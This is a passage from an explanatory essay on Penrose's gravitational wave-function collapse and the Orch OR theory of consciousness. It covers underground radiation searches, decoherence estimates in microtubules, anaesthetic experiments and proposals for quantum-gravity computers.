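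Penrose sees a problem when the body that produces the gravity is in a superposition of two places. Each place comes with its own gravitational field, free fall and version of empty space, and he thinks there is no proper way to combine the two. He infers that the energy of such a superposition is uncertain. Physicists relate the lifetime of an unstable nucleus to the uncertainty in its energy, and Penrose applies the same relation to the lifetime of the superposition.

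This argument is a reason to expect trouble, not a proof. Howl and colleagues acknowledge that the Newtonian description works even when the Earth is in a superposition. The argument therefore persuades only those who would rather give up unlimited superposition than weaken Einstein's principle. It has some independent support, because the physicist Lajos Diósi had derived the same lifetime in the 1980s from the limits on how precisely a gravitational field can be measured.

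### How long would a superposition last?

The average lifetime of a superposition is

τ = ħ/E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions. In *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality*, Penrose (2026) explains E using two identical copies of the object that start in exactly the same place and are pulled apart until they are as far from each other as the two superposed positions. E is the energy this takes if gravity is the only force between them.

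For a uniform sphere of mass M and radius R in two well-separated places, this gives

E = 6GM²/5R

where G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. A water droplet with a radius of 1 micrometre has a mass of 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, so E is 1.4 × 10⁻³³ joules and the superposition lasts about 0.075 seconds. The distance hardly matters once the two positions stop overlapping. If they just touch, E is 0.7GM²/R and the lifetime is 0.13 seconds.

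The size of the droplet matters enormously. Its mass grows as the cube of its radius, so E grows as the fifth power. A droplet ten times as wide would collapse 100,000 times sooner:

| Radius of droplet | Mass | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 micrometres | 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ kg | 24 years |
| 0.1 micrometres | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg | 2 hours |
| 1 micrometre | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 0.075 seconds |
| 10 micrometres | 4.2 × 10⁻¹² kg | 0.75 microseconds |

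This would explain why physicists see superpositions of atoms but never of pointers. The lifetimes are uncertain by a constant factor because some papers define E with an extra 8π, which would make them all about 25 times shorter.

Gravity is very weak, but in Penrose's proposal it could still matter for a speck of water. Physicists usually expect gravity and quantum theory to meet at the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, which is far too small to probe directly. That length depends on the product of ħ and G, which are both tiny. A superposition's lifetime in his proposal depends on their ratio instead, which Howl and colleagues note brings the effect much closer to what a laboratory can test. Penrose thinks gravity only limits how long a superposition can last, and doesn't claim that gravitational forces push anything around in the brain.

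### From a lifetime to a testable theory

The formula alone predicts no side effects, because Penrose did not provide equations for how a collapse unfolds. Diósi provided such equations. In his theory, random noise linked to gravity constantly acts on all matter and makes superpositions of heavy objects collapse after the time τ. The noise also jostles every particle slightly, even in an object that isn't in a noticeable superposition. Protons and electrons are electrically charged, and charged particles give off radiation when jostled. Physicists can therefore test Diósi's theory by watching a lump of ordinary matter for unexplained X-rays or gamma rays.

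Predicting the amount of radiation requires one more number, R₀, the small distance over which the theory spreads each particle's mass. The theory has to spread the mass because if particles were exact points, pulling two copies apart would take infinite energy, and every superposition would collapse instantly. A smaller R₀ makes collapses faster and the radiation stronger, roughly in proportion to 1/R₀³.

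Diósi treated R₀ as an unknown constant for experiments to determine. Penrose suggested setting it to the quantum spread of the particle's position, which leaves nothing to adjust. Physicists call Diósi's dynamics with this choice of R₀ the parameter-free version of the Diósi-Penrose model. For the nuclei in a cold germanium crystal, the spread is about 0.005 nanometres.

### Three underground searches

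The first dedicated search took place in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead cuts cosmic rays by a factor of nearly a million. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, used a germanium crystal 8 centimetres across as both a source of the predicted radiation and its detector. They surrounded it with copper and lead and, for about 62 days, looked for gamma rays with energies between 1 and 3.8 million electronvolts. At these energies, the 32 protons in a germanium nucleus radiate together, which makes their radiation 32² times as strong as a single proton's.

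The detector recorded 576 events in this range, and a simulation of the known radioactivity in the equipment predicted 506. The team didn't regard the difference as convincing evidence of collapse. The difference is also far smaller than the parameter-free model predicts. The team's formula gives 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹/R₀³ events from collapses, with R₀ in metres, which would be about 144,000 events if R₀ were 0.005 nanometres throughout the apparatus. The team concluded that R₀ must be at least 0.054 nanometres.

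Two later experiments have raised this limit. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, compare all three using the same definition of E:

| Experiment | Material | Amount of data | Photon energies (thousand electronvolts) | R₀ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso (2021) | germanium and the surrounding metal | about 62 days | 1,000–3,800 | 0.054 nm |
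| Majorana Demonstrator (2022, corrected 2023) | germanium | 37.5 kilogram-years | 19–100 | 0.087 nm |
| XENONnT (2026) | liquid xenon | 1.16 tonne-years | 1–140 | 0.45 nm |

The Majorana team reported its result in *Search for Spontaneous Radiation from Wavefunction Collapse in the Majorana Demonstrator* (2022) and later corrected the limit. The team had used a different definition of E, so its published number looks larger than the one in the table.

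XENONnT, also at Gran Sasso, is a dark-matter detector containing 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon. An X-ray in the xenon produces a flash of light and knocks electrons loose. An electric field pulls the electrons up into a layer of gas, where they produce a second flash. Together, the two flashes show the X-ray's energy and where it struck.

*Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from July to November 2021. Low-energy X-rays have wavelengths about as long as an atom is wide, so the radiation from an atom's electrons partly cancels the radiation from its protons. This was the first search to account for that cancellation, and it found no significant excess. The same data also ruled out the values that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber originally proposed for collapse without gravity, at least for the standard form of noise.

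### What the searches excluded

The experiments exclude Diósi's random dynamics combined with Penrose's length scale by a wide margin. The XENONnT lower limit on that length is about 90 times the spread of a nucleus in germanium.

Diósi's dynamics are still viable with a larger R₀, but if R₀ is too large, big objects collapse too slowly. Aprile and colleagues cite a calculation that R₀ must be below about 100 nanometres for objects of around 10 micrometres to collapse within a hundredth of a second, before a person could notice the superposition. Values between 0.45 and 100 nanometres remain possible, but they are hard to justify because each nucleus would have to count as more spread out than the atom around it. The average radius of a xenon atom's outermost electron orbits is only 0.12 nanometres.

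Another way to save the theory is to change the noise. Diósi's noise is "white", or equally strong at all frequencies. Noise that was weaker at high frequencies would produce fewer X-rays and could still make heavy objects collapse. Curceanu and colleagues accept this possibility but insist that anyone proposing such noise specify it, so that other experiments can test it.

None of the experiments tested the lifetime formula, because none put a heavy object into a superposition and timed its collapse, and Penrose's argument alone predicts no radiation. Donadi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Penrose's proposal "in the present formulation, is ruled out", which many people took to mean that gravity does not cause collapse. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and two others from the 2021 team, now state the narrower conclusion explicitly.

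### Collapse without heating

Penrose agrees that the Gran Sasso result appears to refute Diósi's prediction that collapses gradually heat matter. In his 2026 paper, he draws on a puzzle from special relativity to propose a kind of collapse that causes no heating.

Suppose a body is in a superposition of two positions, left and right, and a collapse leaves it on the left. Observers moving at high speed relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. For one of them, the right-hand alternative has already disappeared while the left-hand one might still disappear too, so the body could vanish altogether. Maudlin had raised a similar problem in 1995, objecting that Penrose's theory needed a universal "now" that relativity doesn't allow.

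Penrose answers that the body was on the left in "classical reality" from the moment the superposition began, while both alternatives remained in a separate "quantum reality" until the collapse. The body never jumps, so nothing jostles its particles and there is no extra heat or radiation. However, the outcome then seems to be settled before the collapse that decides it, which Penrose calls "seemingly retro-causal".

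This avoids the experimental limits but also removes the side effect that made the theory easy to test. Penrose presents the idea through diagrams and thought experiments and doesn't give equations for the collapse.

In *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy*, Jusufi, Singleton and Lobo (2026) do offer an equation, by adding a gravitational term motivated by string theory to Schrödinger's equation. Their equation involves no randomness, and they argue that the Gran Sasso limits don't apply to it.

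### Putting a heavy object in two places

A direct test would put something heavy into a superposition and check whether it collapsed in the time Penrose predicted. In 2003 William Marshall, Christoph Simon, Penrose and Dirk Bouwmeester proposed doing this with a tiny mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms. A single photon enters a device with two paths, one of which leads to the mirror. The photon takes both paths in superposition, so the mirror is both pushed and not pushed. When the paths meet again, they can still interfere if the mirror's superposition has survived, but not if it has collapsed.

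Researchers have built devices of this type, but Howl and colleagues warn that the mirror's two positions can be at most about a trillionth of a metre apart, which may be too little. The mirror also has to be extremely well isolated, because heat or a stray gas molecule can destroy the superposition and make the interference disappear whether or not Penrose is right.

Existing superpositions are too light, too small or too brief to test Penrose's proposal. Donadi and colleagues list the records as of 2021. Physicists had put rubidium atoms into superpositions half a metre wide, but an atom weighs only 1.4 × 10⁻²⁵ kilograms. They had also put molecules of more than 25,000 atomic mass units into superpositions hundreds of nanometres wide. If such a molecule has a radius of 2 nanometres, its superposition would last roughly 50,000 years according to Penrose's formula. Vibrations in diamond had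 involved about 10¹⁶ carbon atoms but lasted only about a trillionth of a second.

Howl and colleagues suggest testing Penrose's proposal with a Bose-Einstein condensate, a cloud of atoms so cold that they share one quantum state. These clouds are easy to control, and experimenters have held about 100,000 atoms in a superposition 54 centimetres wide for around a second, though a test would need far more atoms. Flattening or stretching the cloud can shorten the superposition's predicted lifetime, which might be easier than adding mass.

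Other physicists plan to test whether gravity can be in a superposition. They would put two spheres of about 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms each into superpositions near each other and see whether gravity entangles them. This would take about 2.5 seconds, but on Penrose's theory the superpositions would collapse after about 0.01 seconds. Entanglement would therefore be strong evidence against his formula. Aaronson wrote in 2016 that he expected quantum theory to pass all such tests, given its 90 years of unbroken success, but was glad that people were running them.

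### Why would collapse be non-computable?

Even if a direct test confirmed the formula exactly, it would not show that anything non-computable happens. A digital computer can calculate τ for the droplet, as we did, and then simulate the collapse in steps of a thousandth of a second. At each step, the superposition would end with a probability of about 1 in 75, and when it ended, a random bit would decide between left and right. The noise in Diósi's version is also random, so a Turing machine with random bits can simulate both versions, and the physical Church-Turing thesis would still hold.

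Random collapses would also be little help to a mathematician. Maudlin points out that if mathematical judgements depended on the random timing of collapses, mathematicians would disagree at random. If their judgements don't depend on the timing, any ordinary collapse theory would do as well as Penrose's.

Penrose replied that Maudlin had misunderstood him. He was interested in which of the superposed states survives, not in when the collapse happens. He suggested that a non-computable law might govern this choice, and that in the brain a single choice could affect many neurons at once, through the microtubules inside them. He gave some reasons in *Shadows of the Mind* for expecting a full theory to work this way, but admitted they were "far from conclusive".

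This reply doesn't explain how quantum outcomes could produce mathematical insight. Quantum theory gives the probability of each outcome, and experiments confirm those probabilities. If the outcomes are otherwise random, they are useless for mathematics, like the random digits in an analogue network's weight. To explain human insight, they would have to follow a hidden pattern that tracks mathematical truth but has looked random in every laboratory experiment so far, and nobody has proposed a law that would produce such a pattern.

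Penrose accepts that no experiment could detect non-computability directly, and compares it with determinism. Physicists confirmed Newton's laws without observing determinism directly, then proved mathematically that the laws are deterministic. They could do the same for non-computability, but only once they have a precise theory to test.

He also sets a very high standard for that theory. An oracle machine is a hypothetical Turing machine with an extra part that can instantly determine whether any ordinary program will stop. It could not solve this halting problem for oracle machines like itself. A second-order oracle machine could, but it could not solve the halting problem for other second-order machines, and so on. Penrose thinks his Gödelian argument applies at every level, so the missing physics must be beyond, or at least different from, all of these machines.

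That makes the argument harder to believe. It was supposed to identify what computers lack, but it rules out far more powerful machines for the same reason. Penrose himself says that it leads into "very nebulous areas of mathematical logic". Chalmers instead proposes that no reasoner can be completely certain of its own soundness, which explains the same pattern without new physics. Aaronson adds that a machine with a halting oracle seems just as "robotic" as one without, so he doesn't see how such powers would explain consciousness either.

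### Can a theory of everything be an algorithm?

A more recent argument for non-computable physics does not depend on the brain. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that a complete theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system with a finite list of axioms, from which space and time would follow by calculation. The system would have to be consistent and contain arithmetic, so by Gödel's theorem there would be true statements it could not prove.

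Faizal and colleagues say that some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the detailed internal state of a particular black hole. They conclude that no algorithm can capture everything about the universe, and that the universe therefore can't be a computer simulation. To complete the theory, they add a set of truths that no program could list. They suggest that Penrose's gravitational collapse might be one way these truths act on the physical world.

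They also point to problems in physics that no algorithm can solve. For example, no program can tell for every possible quantum material whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next.

In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) replies that the argument confuses what a system can prove with what it can do. He uses the Game of Life, a simple set of rules for a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. No program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually settle down, but a laptop can always work out the next step without answering that question.

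The same reply applies to the energy gap. The unsolvable problem is to find one method that works for all materials, including idealised ones of unlimited size. A digital computer can still simulate any finite piece of material, given enough time.

The argument has other problems. Gödel's theorem guarantees an unprovable statement about numbers, but that statement need not describe a black hole or anything else one could observe. Faizal and colleagues also cite the Lucas–Penrose argument as showing that people can grasp truths beyond any formal proof, so their paper can't give that argument much independent support.

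Redden explains that, for the conclusion to follow, nature would have to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next. There is no experimental evidence of any process that does this.

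## Could neurons hold the quantum states that Penrose's theory requires?

Gravity could play a part in thought only if something in the brain stays in superposition until gravity makes it collapse. When Penrose wrote *The Emperor's New Mind*, he knew of nothing in the brain that might do this. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist who had long thought that microtubules process information, suggested them. In the 1990s he and Penrose developed the theory of orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. According to the theory, each collapse of a large, organised superposition in the microtubules is a moment of conscious experience, and its outcome influences what the neurons do next.

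### How Orch OR works

A microtubule is a hollow tube about 25 nanometres wide. Its wall consists of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin, and each neuron contains about a billion tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) describe a cycle that might repeat about 40 times a second, the frequency of a brain rhythm that often accompanies conscious perception:

1. Incoming signals let calcium into the neuron. The calcium activates an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to the microtubules, which sets the starting states of their tubulins.
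2. Each tubulin enters a superposition of two states, which differ in the direction of small electric or magnetic dipoles inside the protein. The tubulins become entangled with one another, even across neighbouring neurons, and together perform something like a quantum computation.
3. Shielding keeps the surroundings from disturbing the superposition. Hameroff and Penrose suggest water-repelling pockets inside each tubulin, ordered water around the tube, and a gel that forms around it and later dissolves. The cell might also pump energy into the microtubules, much as a power supply does in a laser.
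4. The superposition spreads to more tubulins, so its gravitational energy E rises and its average lifetime, ħ/E, falls. Eventually it collapses.
5. Each tubulin is now in one definite state. The pattern of states affects whether the neuron fires. It also affects the synapses, because motor proteins carry supplies to them along the microtubules.

Penrose's claim about computation also requires the superposition to be shielded from its surroundings. If the two become entangled, the surroundings' mass makes the superposition collapse early, and their disorder makes the outcome random. Hameroff and Penrose accept that this randomness would completely mask any non-computable influence on the outcome.

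### How many neurons would it take?

For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, the lifetime formula gives

E = ħ/τ = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴)/0.025 = 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules

Almost all of a protein's mass is in its atomic nuclei. Hameroff and Penrose suppose that each nucleus is in two places a few femtometres (millionths of a nanometre) apart, which is about the width of a nucleus. They estimate the energy for one carbon nucleus as Gm²/a, where m is its mass, 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, and a is its radius, which they take as 2.5 femtometres. The result is about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so the collapse needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin weighs as much as roughly 9,000 carbon atoms, so that many nuclei would make up about 40 billion tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose's own figure is 20 billion, which is close for such a rough estimate.

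If a thousandth of the tubulins in each neuron took part in the superposition, it would extend over 20,000 neurons. Hameroff and Penrose find this encouraging, because other researchers have estimated that tens of thousands of neurons work together in a conscious perception. A slower event, lasting half a second, would need only about a billion tubulins.

Keeping 20,000 neurons in one quantum state for 25 milliseconds would be difficult, so Hameroff and Penrose also propose a faster version, which they call tentative. Two quantum oscillations with frequencies of 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would produce a slow "beat" at the difference between them, 40 hertz, as two slightly mistuned violin strings do. The superposition would then have to survive for only about a ten-millionth of a second. But a collapse after 10⁻⁸ seconds would take 2.5 million times as much energy as one after 25 milliseconds.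 They estimate that this would involve about a billion neurons, in which case about 5 per cent of the tubulins in each would have to take part. Also, in ordinary quantum theory, a state that lasts a ten-millionth of a second has a frequency uncertain by more than a megahertz, so it is unclear what would keep the difference at 40 hertz.

Microtubules could matter for AI even without quantum effects. Hameroff and Penrose calculate that if each of a neuron's billion tubulins acts as a bit and switches ten million times a second, one neuron performs 10¹⁶ operations a second. A brain of 100 billion neurons would perform 10²⁷, about a million times what the Colossus 2 data centre can do. If human-level AI had to reproduce all that switching, it might be out of reach for digital hardware in practice. However, nobody has shown that tubulins compute this way, and by Carlsmith's argument the switching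 would matter only if it changed the signals between neurons.

### The decoherence dispute

A superposition is usable only while nothing in the surroundings records which state the system is in. If one state would deflect a passing ion one way and the other state would deflect it another way, the ion's path records the state, and the two states can no longer interfere. Physicists call this loss decoherence. The builders of many quantum computers use extreme cold and a near-perfect vacuum to limit it, but a neuron is warm and full of salty water.

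In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) estimated how fast decoherence would happen in the brain. He considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so in the superposition each of those ions is both inside and outside the cell, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. A single collision with a water molecule is enough to reveal where an ion is, which destroys the superposition. With a million ions exposed to collisions, the superposition lasts about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

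For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a disturbance that travels along the tube and reverses the tubulins' electric dipoles as it passes. He assumed that the kink had a charge of about a thousand electrons and was in a superposition of two positions at least a tube's width apart. The electric pull of one nearby ion would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, and a 25-millisecond event would need it to last about 250 billion times as long.

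Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that Orch OR has no superpositions of firing neurons and no kinks in two places. They kept the form of Tegmark's microtubule calculation but changed three things:

- The two states are femtometres apart, as the theory supposes for the nuclei, which is ten million times closer than Tegmark assumed.
- Each tubulin acts on nearby ions as a dipole, not as a bare charge.
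- The surrounding water weakens electric forces, by a factor they put at 10.

These changes lengthen the superposition's estimated lifetime to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. The estimate reaches 25 milliseconds only if it also includes the gel, which would keep ions about ten times further away and make the superposition last about a thousand times longer.

Another recalculation, *Quantum Models of Mind*, also used tubulin's dipole but kept a separation similar to Tegmark's, and arrived at 10⁻¹⁰ seconds.

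| Estimate | What is in superposition | Separation | Time until decoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | a neuron firing and not firing | 10 nanometres | 10⁻²⁰ seconds |
| Tegmark | a kink in a microtubule | at least 24 nanometres | 10⁻¹³ seconds |
| *Quantum Models of Mind* | tubulin dipoles | similar to Tegmark's | 10⁻¹⁰ seconds |
| Hagan and colleagues | tubulin dipoles | femtometres | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |
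| Hagan and colleagues, with gel | tubulin dipoles | femtometres | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds |

Hagan and colleagues were right that Tegmark had tested a different model from the one in Penrose's theory. They also noticed that his microtubule formula gives shorter decoherence times at lower temperatures, the opposite of what experimenters find. But they acknowledge that their own formula has the same defect, so it is weak support for the longer times they calculated.

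The femtometre separation is also doubtful. Decoherence of this kind depends on how far electric charge moves. In the electric version of Orch OR, the nuclei move a few femtometres because nearby electrons move about a nanometre, some 400,000 times as far. Using a nanometre in the formula of Hagan and colleagues brings the decoherence time back to around 10⁻¹⁰ seconds.

Their calculation also uses the dipole of a single tubulin, while the theory needs 20 billion tubulins in one joint superposition. If each tubulin has its own nearby ions, any of those ions can decohere the joint state. Even if the decoherence time falls only with the square root of the number of tubulins, the joint superposition decoheres 140,000 times sooner than a single tubulin's.

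Hagan and colleagues cite evidence that gels of the protein actin form and dissolve quickly in neurons, but nobody has shown that such a gel keeps a superposition intact.

Tegmark also argued more generally that even a well-protected quantum system in the brain would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons, because neurons decohere almost instantly. Under Orch OR, microtubules would avoid this by alternating between isolation and communication. This is logically possible, but the microtubules of thousands of neurons would have to become isolated and reopen together dozens of times a second.

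All of these numbers come from calculations with simplified models. The review *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) says that, given the longer decoherence times that Hagan and colleagues found, decoherence may be a weaker objection to Orch OR than other evidence is. Much of that evidence concerns the chemistry of tubulin.

### What exactly is in superposition?

Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2013), in *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness*, complain that Orch OR no longer specifies its qubits, as a design for a quantum computer must. They had tested an earlier version of the theory, in which tubulin switched between two shapes. They concluded that the switch could not work as a qubit because it was an irreversible chemical reaction, and a qubit has to be able to go back and forth between its states.

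Reimers and colleagues also examined the laser-like pumping. In the 1960s the physicist Herbert Fröhlich had predicted that molecules supplied with enough energy would all vibrate together, and Orch OR relied on this to keep the microtubules coherent. They calculated that such a state would be extremely incoherent. Even its non-quantum effects would appear at room temperature only if parts of the system were hotter than 500 kelvin, or about 230 °C.

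Hameroff and Penrose have since dropped the change of shape. Their 2014 list of candidates contains fluctuating electric dipoles, magnetic dipoles from electron spins, and nuclear spins. Reimers and colleagues object that the electric dipoles are momentary fluctuations and have no pair of stable states to serve as 0 and 1. When electrons move in molecules, their coherence usually lasts between 10 femtoseconds and 30 picoseconds. Even 30 picoseconds is about 800 million times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

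Some spins might stay coherent because they interact only weakly with their surroundings. Hameroff and Penrose now favour magnetic dipoles, but they admit that it is less clear how a spin would move nuclei. If flipping a spin hardly moves any mass, then E is tiny and gravity takes far too long to cause a collapse. The theory's other candidate might move enough mass, but it decoheres quickly. *Reply to criticism of the 'Orch OR qubit'* (2014) defends the theory as scientifically justified.

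The theory's supporters point to experiments by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan. The group passed alternating currents through single microtubules and found that the microtubules conducted unusually well at particular frequencies, such as 8.9 megahertz. Hameroff and Penrose call this clear evidence of coherent quantum states at body temperature. But an ordinary radio circuit also responds strongly at particular frequencies, so resonance alone does not establish a superposition. An experimenter would have to show interference or entanglement between the states of different tubulins to demonstrate one.

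### Which versions survive the collapse experiments?

The underground radiation searches affect Orch OR only if collapses jostle matter, as they do in Diósi's version of gravitational collapse. In 2022, Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues applied the Gran Sasso result to Orch OR and concluded that the theory is highly implausible when combined with the simplest model of this kind.

The latest searches rule out Diósi's theory unless each nucleus's mass is spread over at least 0.45 nanometres. Moving a nucleus spread this widely by a few femtometres barely changes the distribution of mass, so by a rough calculation the energy per nucleus drops by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. Orch OR would then need at least ten thousand times as many tubulins as a brain contains. If whole proteins moved by a tenth of their radius, about 10¹⁵ tubulins might be enough, but the greater separation would make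 decoherence much faster.

Penrose's own version predicts no radiation, so the searches do not rule out a form of Orch OR based on it. Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues therefore still regard it as a plausible framework in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025).

### Ultraviolet light in microtubules

The best recent evidence for quantum effects in microtubules concerns how they emit light. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. If many tryptophans sit close together in a regular pattern, they can share a single excitation and emit the light faster than one could alone, a quantum effect called superradiance.

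Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported signs of superradiance in 2024. They calculated how networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans should behave, and measured the fraction of absorbed light that tubulin and microtubules re-emitted. According to Gassab and colleagues, strongly superradiant states made the microtubules more efficient at absorbing ultraviolet light and passing on its energy at lower levels. This might protect cells from ultraviolet damage, a function unrelated to thought.

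The result matters because many people had assumed that no collective quantum effect could occur in such a warm, wet structure. But superradiance releases an excitation's energy quickly, while Orch OR needs a state that lasts. The experiment also did not show microtubules processing information or measure gravitational collapse.

Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock (2026), in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, modelled how long the coherence would last. They simulated one excitation shared among the eight tryptophans of a single tubulin, and also looked at larger assemblies. When the excitation started in the most superradiant state, the coherence was mostly gone after about a nanosecond. When it started in the most "subradiant" state, where the tryptophans' emissions largely cancel, the coherence was still high when the simulation ended at 80 nanoseconds.

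Eighty nanoseconds is not far from what the "beat" version of Orch OR requires, though it is some 300,000 times shorter than 25 milliseconds. However, the simulation followed one excitation in one protein, and the excitation could fade only by emitting light. Heat also constantly shakes a real microtubule, which the basic model leaves out. When the researchers added fixed irregularities in the tryptophans' energies and positions, correlations travelled less well over long distances. The researchers do not assume that neurons compute with ultraviolet excitations. Because the inside of the skull is dark, such excitations would have to come from something like oxidative chemistry.

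### Do anaesthetics work on microtubules?

Anaesthetics reversibly switch off consciousness, so studying where they act could show which parts of a cell consciousness depends on. If Orch OR is right, they should act on microtubules.

In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan, Huang and colleagues tested this with eight male rats. They put each rat in a chamber with the anaesthetic gas isoflurane, turned it on its back at intervals, and noted when it could no longer get to its feet within 30 seconds. After several sessions, they gave the rats epothilone B, a cancer drug that enters the brain and stabilises microtubules, and continued the tests for about three weeks. The people timing the rats did not know when the rats had received the drug.

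With the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds). Seven of the eight rats took longer. The difference was 1.9 times the typical variation between rats, which is a large effect.

Every rat was tested first without the drug and then with it, so the rats might have grown used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this effect was no more than about 40 seconds and not clearly different from zero, and they argue that it cannot explain the 69-second increase. But when they left out eight extreme measurements, the confidence interval for the drug's effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, and tolerance could explain much of that. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer after repeated sessions, though over a longer period of about ten weeks. A better design would give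 half the rats the drug and the other half a dummy injection over the same weeks.

Other studies make a real effect more likely. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a later experiment broadly replicated and extended the rat result with other drugs that act on microtubules. Researchers have also linked microtubules to anaesthesia in tadpoles. The human evidence is mixed. Cancer patients who had taken similar drugs needed more opioid painkillers during surgery, but their heart rates and the amount of anaesthetic they received did not change significantly.

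Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat study, combines these findings into a case for Orch OR. In *Conscious active inference II* (2025), he cites the studies of rats, tadpoles and surgical patients, a mouse study that he says dramatically confirmed the rat result, and reports that anaesthetic gases bind to microtubules. He also argues that a series of separate collapses would explain why perception seems to come in discrete cycles.

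The weak point is the inference from microtubules to quantum states. Neurons use microtubules to transport the materials that synapses need, so a drug that stabilises them could alter how neurons communicate without involving quantum states. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are potentially consistent with such explanations, but they favour the quantum one because it specifically predicted that microtubules would matter. That supports the quantum explanation somewhat, but we cannot tell from a rat's slower loss of balance whether anything in its brain was in superposition, let alone whether gravity ended the superposition.

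One experiment comes closer to the proposed mechanism. In purified microtubules, energy from ultraviolet light normally travels about 6.6 nanometres from one tryptophan to another. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the anaesthetic etomidate cut this to 5.6 nanometres and isoflurane to 5.8. Even without an anaesthetic, the energy does not travel the length of one tubulin protein, which is about 8 nanometres. The researchers who made the measurements thought the anaesthetics weakened the electric interactions between tryptophans, which would be a modest chemical effect.

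A more demanding test would use many anaesthetics at several doses. *Quantum theories of consciousness* suggests measuring how much each one disturbs energy transfer or vibrations in microtubules. If Orch OR is right, the drugs that disturb these most should also make animals unconscious at the lowest doses. So far, such a match has appeared only in computer models.

### Does experience come when a superposition forms?

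Hartmut Neven, whose case for quantum AI came up earlier, proposed in 2024 with the neuroscientist Christof Koch and others that conscious experience arises when a superposition forms, not when it collapses, as Penrose holds. Entanglement would join many parts of the brain into a single state, which would explain why experience feels unified.

This conjecture needs no gravitational collapse and no change to quantum theory, so it gives no reason to think that the brain does anything non-computable. But it has to explain why we should care about some superpositions and not others, since superpositions form constantly in every molecule.

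The two ideas have different implications for quantum computers. In *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* (2021), Neven and colleagues calculated that their superconducting qubits would last 2.5 × 10²⁹ seconds, hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe, if only gravity could make them collapse. The real qubits lost coherence after 25 microseconds. On Penrose's view, gravitational collapse would practically never happen in the qubits, though it could happen in the heavier electronics that read them out. On Neven's newer view, the qubits might have some form of experience whenever they enter a superposition.

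Neven and his colleagues suggest testing the conjecture by entangling qubits in a person's brain with those of a quantum computer. If the conjecture is right, the larger joint superposition should give the person a richer experience, which they could describe. To rule out ordinary stimulation as the cause, the experimenters would have to compare this with a link that sends the same signals but creates no entanglement. The experiment also requires usable qubits in the brain, which nobody has found yet.

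Xenon is an anaesthetic gas that barely reacts with anything, and its isotopes have almost identical chemistry. Some of them have nuclear spin, a quantum property that makes a nucleus act like a tiny magnet. Khan and colleagues describe an experiment in which the isotopes with spin were less effective at anaesthetising mice. Polarisability, which is how easily an electric field distorts an atom, could not explain the difference.

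If other laboratories confirm the result, it will be hard to explain anaesthesia without a role for nuclear spin. But spins influence some ordinary chemical reactions by affecting pairs of electrons that stay linked for around a microsecond. An effect like that could change how well xenon works without any superposition extending across the brain. To support Neven's conjecture over this simpler explanation, an experiment would have to detect entanglement in living neurons and show that it disappears when the animal loses consciousness.

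## What could a quantum-gravity computer compute?

Penrose looks for a non-computable process in the physics that would unite quantum theory and gravity. Even if neurons don't use that physics, engineers might one day build a computer that does. Nobody has a complete theory of quantum gravity, so researchers take one feature they expect the theory to have, add it to a mathematical model of an ordinary computer, and prove what the result could compute. Most of these machines would at best be faster than a quantum computer. The exceptions use time loops or special black holes, and some of them could solve the halting problem.

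### Hardy's computer without time steps

Hardy, a physicist at the Perimeter Institute, defines a quantum-gravity computer as one for which effects particular to quantum gravity are important. He expects these effects to involve the order of cause and effect. In general relativity, matter curves spacetime, and the curvature determines which events can influence which others. In quantum theory, anything that can vary can also be in superposition. A theory combining the two would probably allow pairs of events with no fact about whether one could have influenced the other. Physicists call this indefinite causal structure.

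Digital and quantum computers both work in steps, each updating the state the last one left. Without a definite before and after, there are no steps, so Hardy defines a computer more loosely, as a physical device whose output depends on its input according to rules that we know well enough.

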